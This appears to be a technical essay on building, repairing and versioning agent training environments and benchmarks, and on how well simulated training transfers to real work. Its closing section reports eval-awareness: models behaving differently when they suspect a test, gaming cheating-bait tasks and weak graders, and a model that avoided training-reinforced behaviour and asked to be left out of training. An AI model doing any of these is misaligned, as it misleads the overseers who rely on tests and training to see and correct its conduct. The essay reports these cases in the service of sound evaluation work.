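Most defects are present from the first day, but nobody notices them until an agent does something the builder didn't expect. One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. An agent can reasonably double-space the empty line or leave it alone, but the original grader rejected one of those choices. Training exposes defects quickly because agents make so many attempts. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 attempts per step produces over half a million.

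The maker of the copied software decides when it changes. If a task depends on a live website, a change can break the task. XLANG Lab lists a speed-test site that removed the export button a task needed and a car rental site that began asking visitors to prove they were human. A self-hosted copy keeps working when the real product changes, so agents keep passing tasks on outdated screens and no failed attempt alerts the builder. Someone has to compare the copy with the real product, for example by repeating a set of recorded calls on a test account every month.

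Self-hosted benchmarks can still depend on outside files. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluates agents on a corrected version of WebArena, which runs its own copies of websites. About ten months after the corrected version came out, 23 of the 812 tasks couldn't be reproduced because a Wikipedia download was no longer available.

How quickly tasks become too easy depends on how fast models improve. On SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. At that pace, the pass rate on a task set goes from 30% to 70% in under six months. It can happen much sooner in training, where the model practises on the tasks themselves. Repairing the tasks doesn't help, so the builder has to add harder ones. Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, for example, gained a banking domain with 698 policy documents for the agent to search. At the domain's release,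 the best model tested, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks.

### Working out why an attempt failed

A score of 0 can come from any part of the system, so a builder needs a fixed order of checks. Pandya and colleagues label each fault in Echoverse by the layer that has to change: database, server code, interface, task text or grader. They treat infrastructure as a separate engineering matter and have no label for it, but a team running its own training needs one. The table starts with the quickest check.

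| Source of the failure | Evidence | Example in the lamp shop | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The log shows a crash or a lost connection | The server stops before saving the refund | Give the attempt no score |
| Application | The reference solution fails and leaves the wrong records | Refunding the lamp changes the status of the whole order | Repair the code or the starting data |
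| Grader | A correct attempt leaves the right records but scores 0 | The grader rejects a helpful note on the order | Correct the grader and rescore old attempts |
| Task text | A person with only the agent's information makes a reasonable choice that the grader rejects | Two lamps qualify for a refund | Clarify the request or accept both answers |
| Agent | None of the other explanations fits | The agent refunds the mugs | Keep the task and train on it |

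If an application has a graphical interface, the reference solution has to use that interface too. Agents couldn't operate the guest-count control on Echoverse's lodging site, but a script that called the server directly would have missed the problem because it could book rooms without using the control.

When the cause of a failure is unclear, Pandya and colleagues assume the environment is at fault, because withholding a sound task does less harm than training on a broken one. That seems right for a single task, but applying the rule routinely could remove the hardest tasks, since those produce the most unexplained failures.

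Triage also becomes more important as models improve, because broken tasks make up a larger share of the failures. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are broken and reject every attempt. A model that solves 30% of the sound tasks fails 73 tasks, of which 14% are broken. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails 19, and more than half of those are broken. Real audits fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 coding tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults.

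Models can do much of this work, but they miss some faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while engineers reviewing the same 286 found 249. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent process chose it in 4.1%. Triage of failed attempts can't find such tests, because the attempts they wrongly accept count as successes, so someone also has to read a sample of the passes.

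### Repairs that don't make the goal easier

Pandya and colleagues allow a repair to change the application, the task text or the grader, as long as the task still requires at least as much of the agent as before. Without this rule, an automated repair system could raise pass rates by removing whatever made a task difficult. For example, if a repair deleted Dana's older lamp order in the lamp shop, agents that refund the first lamp they find could pass without reading her message carefully.

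Clarifying a request can also make the task slightly easier. One WebArena task requires the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and agents wrote the addresses in many different forms. ServiceNow's corrected version requires a name, a state and a postcode. These answers are much easier to grade, but an agent no longer has to find the street. Under a strict reading of Echoverse's rule, the change would count as a step backwards.

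The rule also doesn't cover tasks that the builder drops. Echoverse exports a task set once at least 95% of the surviving tasks pass verification, so a builder can reach that figure by discarding failing tasks instead of repairing them. A builder should record how many tasks were dropped and whether they were harder than the rest.

### Echoverse's repair rounds

One fault often blocks many tasks, so Echoverse's agents start with the fault that affects the most tasks. On the lodging site, fixing the guest-count control raised an agent's completion rate on affected bookings from 48% to 78%. On the forum, interface fixes and faster page loading let agents solve 36 of a set of 37 tasks that had all failed before.

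In the chat application, the grader no longer matched the data. Making them match again raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%. The lamp shop would have the same problem if the builder loaded a new price list with the lamp at $65 but left the grader checking for a $60 refund.

Training results also improved after repairs. A model trained on the lodging site's original tasks scored 16.2%, and one trained after two rounds of repair scored 38.5%. However, each model was tested on tasks from its own version of the site, and the repaired site supported tasks that had been impossible before. The 22-point rise therefore combines the effects of better training, a better application and a different test. Pandya and colleagues argue that these effects can't be separated because the application determines which tasks can exist, but they could at least have held the test constant by running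 both models on the repaired site's test.

### What happened to public benchmarks

Public benchmarks provide the best dated record of repairs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened tasks from SWE-bench. Later, in similar work, ServiceNow checked WebArena in *WebArena-Verified*, and Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected τ-bench by hand in *SABER*. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 of its command-line tasks in May 2026.

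| Revision | Months | Tasks affected | Main faults | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (October 2023) to SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) | 10 | 68% of 1,699 reviewed tasks removed | Vague problem descriptions; tests that reject correct fixes | GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified to OpenAI's withdrawal (February 2026) | 18 | At least 16% faulty | Tests too strict or checking unstated features; memorised solutions | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
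| WebArena (2023) to WebArena Verified (December 2025) | 24–35 | All 812 audited | Faulty text matching; ambiguous requests | Wrongly rejected attempts fell by about 11% for one agent |
| OSWorld (April 2024) to OSWorld-Verified (July 2025) | 15 | About 300 reported problems | Changed or blocked websites; expired dates; ambiguous requests; strict graders | – |
| τ-bench (June 2024) to τ-bench Verified (December 2025) | 18 | 51% had vague instructions | Wrong answers; missing details | GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9% on airline tasks |
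| τ-bench to τ³-bench (March 2026) | 21 | More than 75 fixes | Wrong expected actions; ambiguity | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 (May 2026) | – | 28 tasks | Changes in outside software; wrong resource limits; instructions that didn't match tests | Every task now has at least one success |

The "tasks affected" column counts different things in different rows. OpenAI dropped a SWE-bench task if any one of its three reviewers found a serious fault, so the 68% includes some sound tasks. The OSWorld figure counts 300 reported problems, and several could concern the same task.

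GPT-4o's score rose partly because SWE-bench Verified has fewer long tasks, which makes the mix easier. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the removed tasks were impossible.

Corrections can change which model looks best. These are the scores that Cuadron and colleagues report for three models on τ-bench before and after their corrections, each averaged over three runs:

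| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after a team corrected them, with no change to the model. One original answer required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate that the airline's policy didn't allow, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The team also gave the simulated customers more detailed instructions, which may have made the tasks easier and accounted for part of the rise. Princeton simply removed faulty tasks from its leaderboard, which keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

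A benchmark can still contain many faulty tasks after a careful revision. Epoch AI had been confident that only 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty. OpenAI's later audit found about 82 faulty tasks out of 500, and it didn't examine the tasks that o3 solved reliably. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best model already had 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

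OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI retracted that advice on 8 July, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' history.

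### How often to expect a revision

The major revisions in the table came between 10 months and nearly three years after the original release. These intervals measure how long faults lasted before somebody published a correction. Most of the wrong answers and ambiguous requests had been there from the start, so the intervals don't measure how often new faults appear. Builders also can't use them as a monthly repair rate for budgeting.

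In benchmarks where the share of faulty tasks is known, it ranges from about a sixth to two-thirds, even though most of their creators took care over them. A builder should therefore expect to repair or drop many of the tasks in any new set, and to find more faults after the first round of revisions.

Private training sets may follow a different pattern. Benchmark maintainers have a reason to leave tasks alone, because every change makes old scores harder to compare. XLANG Lab changed graders wherever possible and edited task descriptions only when it had to. A training team has less need for comparable scores and can fix a task the same day. It also sees every attempt, while benchmark maintainers depend on users to report faults. XLANG Lab found that most people who discover a fault have no motivation to report it, and some quietly correct their own copy. But a private set has no outside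 users to find faults its owners have missed. The benchmarks in the table may not be typical even of public benchmarks, because they are popular and someone chose to audit them.

Echoverse is the closest published example of a training set under repair. Its team releases a new version of the application with each round of repairs, which suggests that the application changes much more often than any benchmark does. However, Echoverse reports only the rounds, without calendar dates.

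Tying inspections to events therefore makes more sense than doing them at a fixed interval. The builder can run every reference solution each night to catch a broken application within a day. A fuller review is worthwhile when a new model starts training, when failures cluster around one screen or tool, or when the maker of the copied product releases a major update.

### Keeping track of versions

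Many published scores for the same benchmark come from different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI ran 477 for two of its models. The "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks in the abstract of *WebArena Verified* but 258 in the released software. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives agents a copy with the project history hidden and GitHub blocked, but the official copies may still leave both accessible.

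ServiceNow gives each WebArena task a revision number that goes up whenever the task changes. A training environment needs revision numbers for its application code, starting data, task text, grader and resource limits, and for any model that plays the customer or judges the result. Every attempt should store all of these numbers, and old versions should stay runnable. According to EvalScope's *tau3-bench*, τ²-bench and τ³-bench use the same package name and can't be installed side by side, so comparing them takes two separate installations.

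To compare scores across a revision, the builder should run one unchanged model on both versions. Without that check, GPT-5's 34-point rise on the corrected airline tasks could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

### When to regrade and when to run again

If only the grader has changed, the builder can rescore old attempts without running the agent again. This requires saving each attempt's final database or state difference, its files and messages, and all its calls and responses. ServiceNow similarly records network traffic, which lets its graders score an attempt after the websites have been shut down.

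A new run is necessary when a change could have affected what the agent saw or did.

| What changed | What to do with old attempts |
|---|---|
| Grader | Regrade them from the saved records |
| Task text, tool descriptions or the simulated customer's instructions | Run the task again |
| Application code or starting data | Replay the saved calls, and run the task again if any response differs |
| Step, time or memory limits | Run the task again if any attempt reached the old limit or would exceed the new one |

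In each case the builder should repeat all attempts at the affected task, because repeating only the failures inflates the pass rate. If the model solves a task half the time, repeating each failure once would raise the apparent rate from 50% to 75%.

Regrading corrects a report but can't undo training on the wrong rewards. Whether the training run needs repeating depends on the fault. A broken task on which every attempt scored 0 wasted compute, but under group-relative training with a single final score it produced no update, so there is nothing to undo. Scattered grading errors mostly slow learning. If the model earned rewards by exploiting a loophole, it is safest to return to a copy of the model saved before it first did so, repair the task and continue from there. The stored version numbers and scores can be used to find that point.

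### When to retire a task

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would retire a task at a pass rate of about 70%, when almost every group of eight attempts still contains both passes and failures. Retiring it then makes sense because harder tasks would make better use of the same compute. A team with few harder tasks could reasonably wait until about 90%, when mixed groups become much rarer.

Sixty-four attempts are enough evidence to retire a task, but one good group isn't. A task with a true pass rate of 50% would reach 70% over 64 attempts only about once in a thousand times. The builder should also read some of the successful attempts before retiring a task, especially if its pass rate rose suddenly, because the model may have found a loophole.

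Tasks may also need to be retired because their answers have leaked. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced parts of the task description and the exact fix. Training tasks built from public code have the same weakness. A model can pass them by remembering the fix, so they look easier than they are and give the model little practice at finding bugs.

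Replacing a task is sometimes cheaper than repairing it. Repairs in OSWorld took 1.4 days per problem, which would cost $700 at an assumed $500 per working day, while new tasks mostly sell for $200 to $2,000. Repair is clearly the better choice when one fix restores dozens of tasks, as it did in Echoverse.

Retired tasks are still worth keeping because they can reveal later problems. If a model that has long passed a task 95% of the time suddenly drops to 40%, either an update has broken the application or training has made the model worse at the task. Running the reference solution will usually show which.

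## Whether training in simulated work improves performance on real work

The purpose of a training environment is to make a model better at work outside it. The table orders the main published results by how much the test differed from the training environment. Each row gives one model's success rate before and after training.

| Distance from training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same applications | Echoverse, average of ten applications | 27.8% | 63.0% |
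| | Corecraft, tasks held back from training | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Same desktop programs, another team's tasks | OSWorld-Verified, smaller CUA-Gym model | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| | OSWorld-Verified, larger CUA-Gym model | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| New versions of a practised control | Echoverse, unseen date pickers | 34.0% | 52.0% |
| | Echoverse, unseen search filters | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| Other benchmarks | WebArena, smaller CUA-Gym model | 40.8% | 44.5% |
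| | WebArena, larger CUA-Gym model | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| | τ²-bench shop tasks, Corecraft model | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| | Toolathlon, Corecraft model | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Live websites | WebVoyager, Echoverse model | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| | Online-Mind2Web, Echoverse model | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| | Unseen websites, WebGym model (trained on live sites) | 26.2% | 42.9% |
| Paid work | – | – | – |

Gains mostly shrink as the test becomes less like the training environment. Echoverse illustrates this best because Pandya and colleagues tested one 9-billion-parameter model on tasks with varying similarity to its training. After imitating 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4, the model gained 35 points in the ten full applications, about 20 on controls it hadn't seen, and 3 to 5 on live websites. The smaller gain on live websites may partly reflect a difference in tasks, since the live benchmarks mostly test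 finding information, while Echoverse mostly trains a model to change records behind a login.

### Inside the training software

Some of the 35 points must come from learning the details of particular applications, such as where a menu is or what a status label means. This knowledge is much more valuable to a company whose staff use the same product all day than to anyone else.

Pandya and colleagues also trained separate models on date pickers alone and search filters alone, which gives a better idea of what carries over. Practising only search filters raised the score on unseen date pickers from 34.0% to 50.7%, almost as high as practising date pickers (54.0%). Practising only date pickers raised the score on unseen filters from 62.8% to 82.1%, compared with 84.1% for filter practice. So most of the gain had little to do with the specific control practised. The models probably learned more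 general habits, like checking that a click has worked, though the experiment doesn't identify them. Even the model trained on both controls scored only 57.3% on date pickers, far below GPT-5.4's 94.7%.

Mehta and colleagues used Corecraft, Surge AI's simulated support desk, to train a much larger model, the 357-billion-parameter GLM 4.6, with reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000 training tasks. After training, it passed about 17 more of the 150 held-out tasks than before, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 33.5%.

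CUA-Gym's results on OSWorld-Verified look like a test on an outside benchmark, but they belong nearer to home. In a blog post about the project, Wang says that the 16 desktop programs in the training set came from OSWorld. The tasks were new to the model and the software wasn't. (The post also gives the larger model's final score as 70.2%. The figure of 72.6% is from the paper.)

Wang and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks. Imitation left the smaller model at about 53%, slightly below where it started, so its whole gain came from reinforcement learning. After both stages, it matched the untrained larger model, which has about ten times as many parameters.

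### Other benchmarks

WebArena is a stricter test for CUA-Gym because none of its websites were among the 94 mock applications. The smaller model gained 3.7 points on WebArena and the larger model gained 2.0. The larger model's gain could be due to chance, because two points is about 16 of WebArena's 812 tasks and Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest experiments only once.

Training helped the larger model catch up with Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly on software it had practised with. Its deficit fell from 10.7 points to 0.3 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests that software, but only from 11.6 to 9.6 on WebArena.

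Training in Corecraft improved the model's performance on other benchmarks. Its improvement on τ²-bench is less surprising, since both environments involve customer service for a shop. On a function-calling benchmark, its score rose from 91.0% to 95.5% on tasks that need several calls at once and from 91.5% to 93.5% on simple ones. Toolathlon differs more from Corecraft, with 108 tasks that cover 32 applications and 604 tools and include managing servers and grading coursework. Mehta and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times, and the model solved 10 tasks in every run before training and 19 afterwards. This consistency matters to employers because an agent that succeeds only sometimes needs constant checking. The trained model also took more turns per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9. It remained weak on monitoring tasks and on tasks in the note-taking application Notion, none of which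 it solved in every run.

Surge AI sells training environments, and Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of this one. Their experiment can't support that explanation because they didn't train the same model on a simpler version of the support desk, a comparison they list as future work. SynthAPI's much cruder generated applications also produced large gains on AppWorld, so transfer alone is weak evidence that realism caused it.

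### Live websites

Pandya and colleagues tested their main model on live websites both through a hosted browser service that avoids blocks on automated traffic and directly from a data centre.

| Benchmark | Browser | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Hosted | 66.5% | 71.5% | 5.0 |
| WebVoyager | Data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% | 4.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted | 40.5% | 43.4% | 2.9 |
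| Online-Mind2Web | Data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% | 7.7 |

All four results improved, and no live website was in the training data. But Online-Mind2Web has only 300 tasks, so the 2.9-point gain is about nine tasks and could easily be chance. The hosted results are the better measure of skill at using websites. The larger gain without the service might mean that the trained model copes better when a site blocks it, but nobody has checked this.

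Training on a copy of a particular kind of site may help more. When the team added its code-hosting application to an earlier training mix, the score on the live GitHub site rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. Those percentages match 24 and 26 successes in 41 tasks, a difference of two tasks.

WebGym has the largest gain on live sites, and it also trained on them. Its test has 1,167 tasks, each from a different website that was absent from the training set. A rise of 16.7 points on that many tasks is far too large to be due to chance. The reported scores are the highest each run reached on the test set, which inflates them slightly. Bai and colleagues also checked the model that judged the attempts against human judgments on only 80 attempts.

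The gap between WebGym's gain of 16.7 points and Echoverse's gain of 3 to 5 doesn't show that practice on live sites works several times better, because the starting models, tests and judges were all different, and WebGym's model had much more room to improve. A fair comparison would train the same starting model each way and test both versions on the same sites.

WebGym's experiments are more useful for showing which training choices affect performance on unfamiliar sites:

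| Training set-up | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed, mostly harder tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, mostly harder tasks | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Tasks drawn evenly from the whole collection | 38.2% |
| The same, with shorter step limits | 42.9% |

Training on easy tasks worked surprisingly well, probably because they make up about 80% of the collection and cover the most websites. Concentrating on hard tasks meant repeating a smaller set, and scores eventually began to fall. The biggest single improvement came from cutting the limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 steps to 10, 20 and 30. Bai and colleagues suggest that the tighter limits keep the model from learning from successful attempts with many unnecessary steps. Their method learns only from successful attempts, so the same limits might not help with group-relative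 training.

### Deep and shallow environments

Pandya and colleagues also ran the most direct published test of whether models learn more from a more faithful environment. They chose two live sites from WebVoyager, the recipe site Allrecipes and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and built a shallow and a deep environment for each. Tasks in the shallow environments were short and self-contained, while in the deep ones an early action changed what the agent could do later. They trained one model on successful attempts from the shallow environments and another on successful attempts from the deep ones, then tested both on the live sites.

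| Live site | Before training | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

If the effect is real, training in a shallow environment can do harm, since the model trained in one scored lower on Allrecipes. The paper's explanation is that an easy environment never penalizes bad habits, such as going in circles or clicking again on something that doesn't respond. After training in a deep environment, the agent ran out of steps on 9 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15.

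The samples are small, however. There were 37 Hugging Face tasks, so the gain is about six tasks, and a gap that size between two equally good models wouldn't be very unusual. The Allrecipes figures are consistent with 40 tasks, in which case each change is two tasks. The team therefore presents the result as evidence that shallow training can do harm, without estimating how much depth helps.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more faithful behaviour from the effect of longer tasks, because the deep environment had both. Perhaps the model only needed practice at long tasks. A builder could test this by training a third model on short tasks in the deep application. The training sets were also similar in size but not matched attempt for attempt. All of the training was supervised, so reinforcement learning might give a different result.

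### Measuring paid work

None of Echoverse, CUA-Gym, Corecraft and WebGym compared a model's performance on paid work in an organisation before and after training. Rising scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't establish whether training in simulated work helps, because each new model also differs from earlier ones in its base model, its other training data and often its tools.

A laboratory could run the missing study without waiting for a new model by saving one copy of an existing model just before training in simulated office work and another just after. It would give both copies the same real jobs, tools and time limits, and people who do that work would judge the results without knowing which copy produced them.

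The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the earlier copy does acceptable work on 30% of jobs and the later one on 40%. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take around 350 jobs for each copy. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 90 each. Giving both copies the same jobs reduces these numbers somewhat. But judging 700 pieces of work, at an hour each, would still take one expert more than four months of full-time work.

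The study should also record how many minutes of correction each job needed, because acceptance alone would not show the full benefit. Mehta and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in use took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. When agents are used this way, training might help mainly by saving people's time.

### Which kinds of realism matter

In the meantime, builders have to decide what to copy faithfully. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) borrows an approach from robotics and divides the gap between simulation and reality into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. An application's appearance falls under observations, but most of what people mean by a realistic application falls under transitions, which cover how the software behaves, how its data affects a search, and how other people respond. The evidence differs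 a lot across these four parts.

Matching the exact appearance of real software seems to matter least. Both models scored higher on WebArena after training, even though it includes none of CUA-Gym's mock applications, but they improved less there than on the software they had practised with. Echoverse used many date-picker designs instead of one accurate copy, and the model improved on designs it hadn't seen. Varied designs are probably more useful than a pixel-perfect copy, and language models can now generate them cheaply.

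The comparison of deep and shallow environments suggests that realistic tool behaviour matters, subject to the limits of that experiment. Real tools also behave in ways that few builders would think to simulate. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for this gap between simulated and real tools, cites a fault report about a network-management tool that had a misleading filter description and silently returned every record. In another report, two servers offered tools with the same name, which made the agent's software hang. An agent trained on tools that always match their descriptions has no reason to check whether a filter worked.

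The best evidence about data is still SynthAPI's finding that extra, irrelevant records help when there are many training tasks. Corecraft's messy records may also help, but there is no cleaner version of Corecraft to compare it with, so their effect is unknown.

The effect of simulated consequences is harder to assess. In a deep environment, a wrong choice can close off later ones, and the same experiment suggests that this helps. But every simulated mistake disappears at the next reset. An agent that refunds the wrong order in training loses only a point of reward, while the same mistake in a real shop loses money and perhaps a customer. A grader can imitate this by penalising harmful changes more heavily than unfinished work, but none of the four projects tested whether that makes agents more careful with real accounts.

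Most simulations are weakest at imitating the people an agent deals with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) treats simulated users as a separate sim-to-real problem and cites Seshadri and colleagues, who call them unreliable proxies for human users. If the environment is for a support agent, the builder has most reason to spend money on real people for this part.

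### Clean worlds and messy ones

Wang's team first tried to train on real services but found that they couldn't supply fresh, separate copies on demand. Wang concluded that computer-use models need an interface that responds to clicks and typing as the real product would, with a state the builder can set, inspect and reset, but that the environment doesn't have to be authentic. On this view, the gains on WebArena confirm that mock applications teach something general.

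The WebArena results confirm that the learning isn't tied to one set of mock-ups. But WebArena also runs on copies of websites, hosted by whoever runs the test, so the results show transfer from some simulated sites to others. CUA-Gym's mock applications leave out delays, server failures, real logins and links to outside services, and WebArena is a poor test of whether these omissions matter. Wang also says that the 94 applications share the same biases because one pipeline generated them all, and would like experts in each product to build better ones.

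The objection is that agents trained in clean environments learn habits that fail in messy ones. *Learning to Act under Noise* supports this fairly directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved scores in clean tests, but much of the gain disappeared when the user's instructions were ambiguous or the tools gave imperfect answers. Adding such problems during training made the agent more robust and also raised its scores in clean tests. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which training with noise kept standard scores the same or raised them slightly, and led to large gains under noisy conditions.

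Too much noise can hurt training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during training, with a message that the tool was unavailable. A 3-billion-parameter model tolerated a low failure rate, but at 10% it learned more slowly and less steadily. At that rate, about 65% of attempts with ten calls would hit at least one failure (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The final tests had no failures, so they could measure whether the noise hurt performance but not whether it helped the model learn to handle failures. An agent also can't learn much from random errors it has no way to fix.

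The LongCat team's method avoids most of this problem by starting with mild disturbances and making them stronger and more varied only once the model handles the current level well. This seems the best approach to copy, along with testing the model in both clean and noisy conditions. The noise in these tests is also artificial, so a builder should take examples of noise from the real product's logs wherever possible.

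The training method also matters. Pandya and colleagues point out that a set of only successful demonstrations contains few examples of an agent noticing a mistake and undoing it. Adding the stronger model's failures wouldn't help much, because a small model makes different mistakes, such as misreading a plainly visible button. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own mistakes, but it can learn to recover from them only if the environment lets it make them and then continue.

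### Models that recognise a test

A simulation can also differ from real work in that the model may realise it is in one. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that models often say they recognise a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

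Hsu and Arnesen compared how agents handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed the results in opposite directions. What the model thinks the task is measuring seems to matter more than whether it thinks the task is real.

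*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that peralice calls very tentative. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line to the prompt to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak grader in an ordinary programming task.

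Something similar to these test results can happen during training. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that during reinforcement learning, a model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training.

For basic skills, it probably matters little whether the model can tell a simulated shop from a real one. An agent that can find the right lamp order in a simulated shop can use the same skill in a real one. The risk is greater for conduct, such as asking before deleting something or admitting that a job is unfinished. If the model can tell the difference, training can reward good conduct in simulated shops without making it a habit in real ones, and scores inside the environment will be equally good either way.

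A builder can remove the most obvious clues that the work is simulated, such as a company with seven orders, customers whose email addresses all end in example.com, or a year of records created in the same minute. Some models will still recognize the simulation, and newer ones are likely to notice subtler signs. It is therefore also worth comparing how often the agent makes the right choice in the simulation and in supervised real use, on a few decisions that occur in both, such as whether to confirm an unusual refund.
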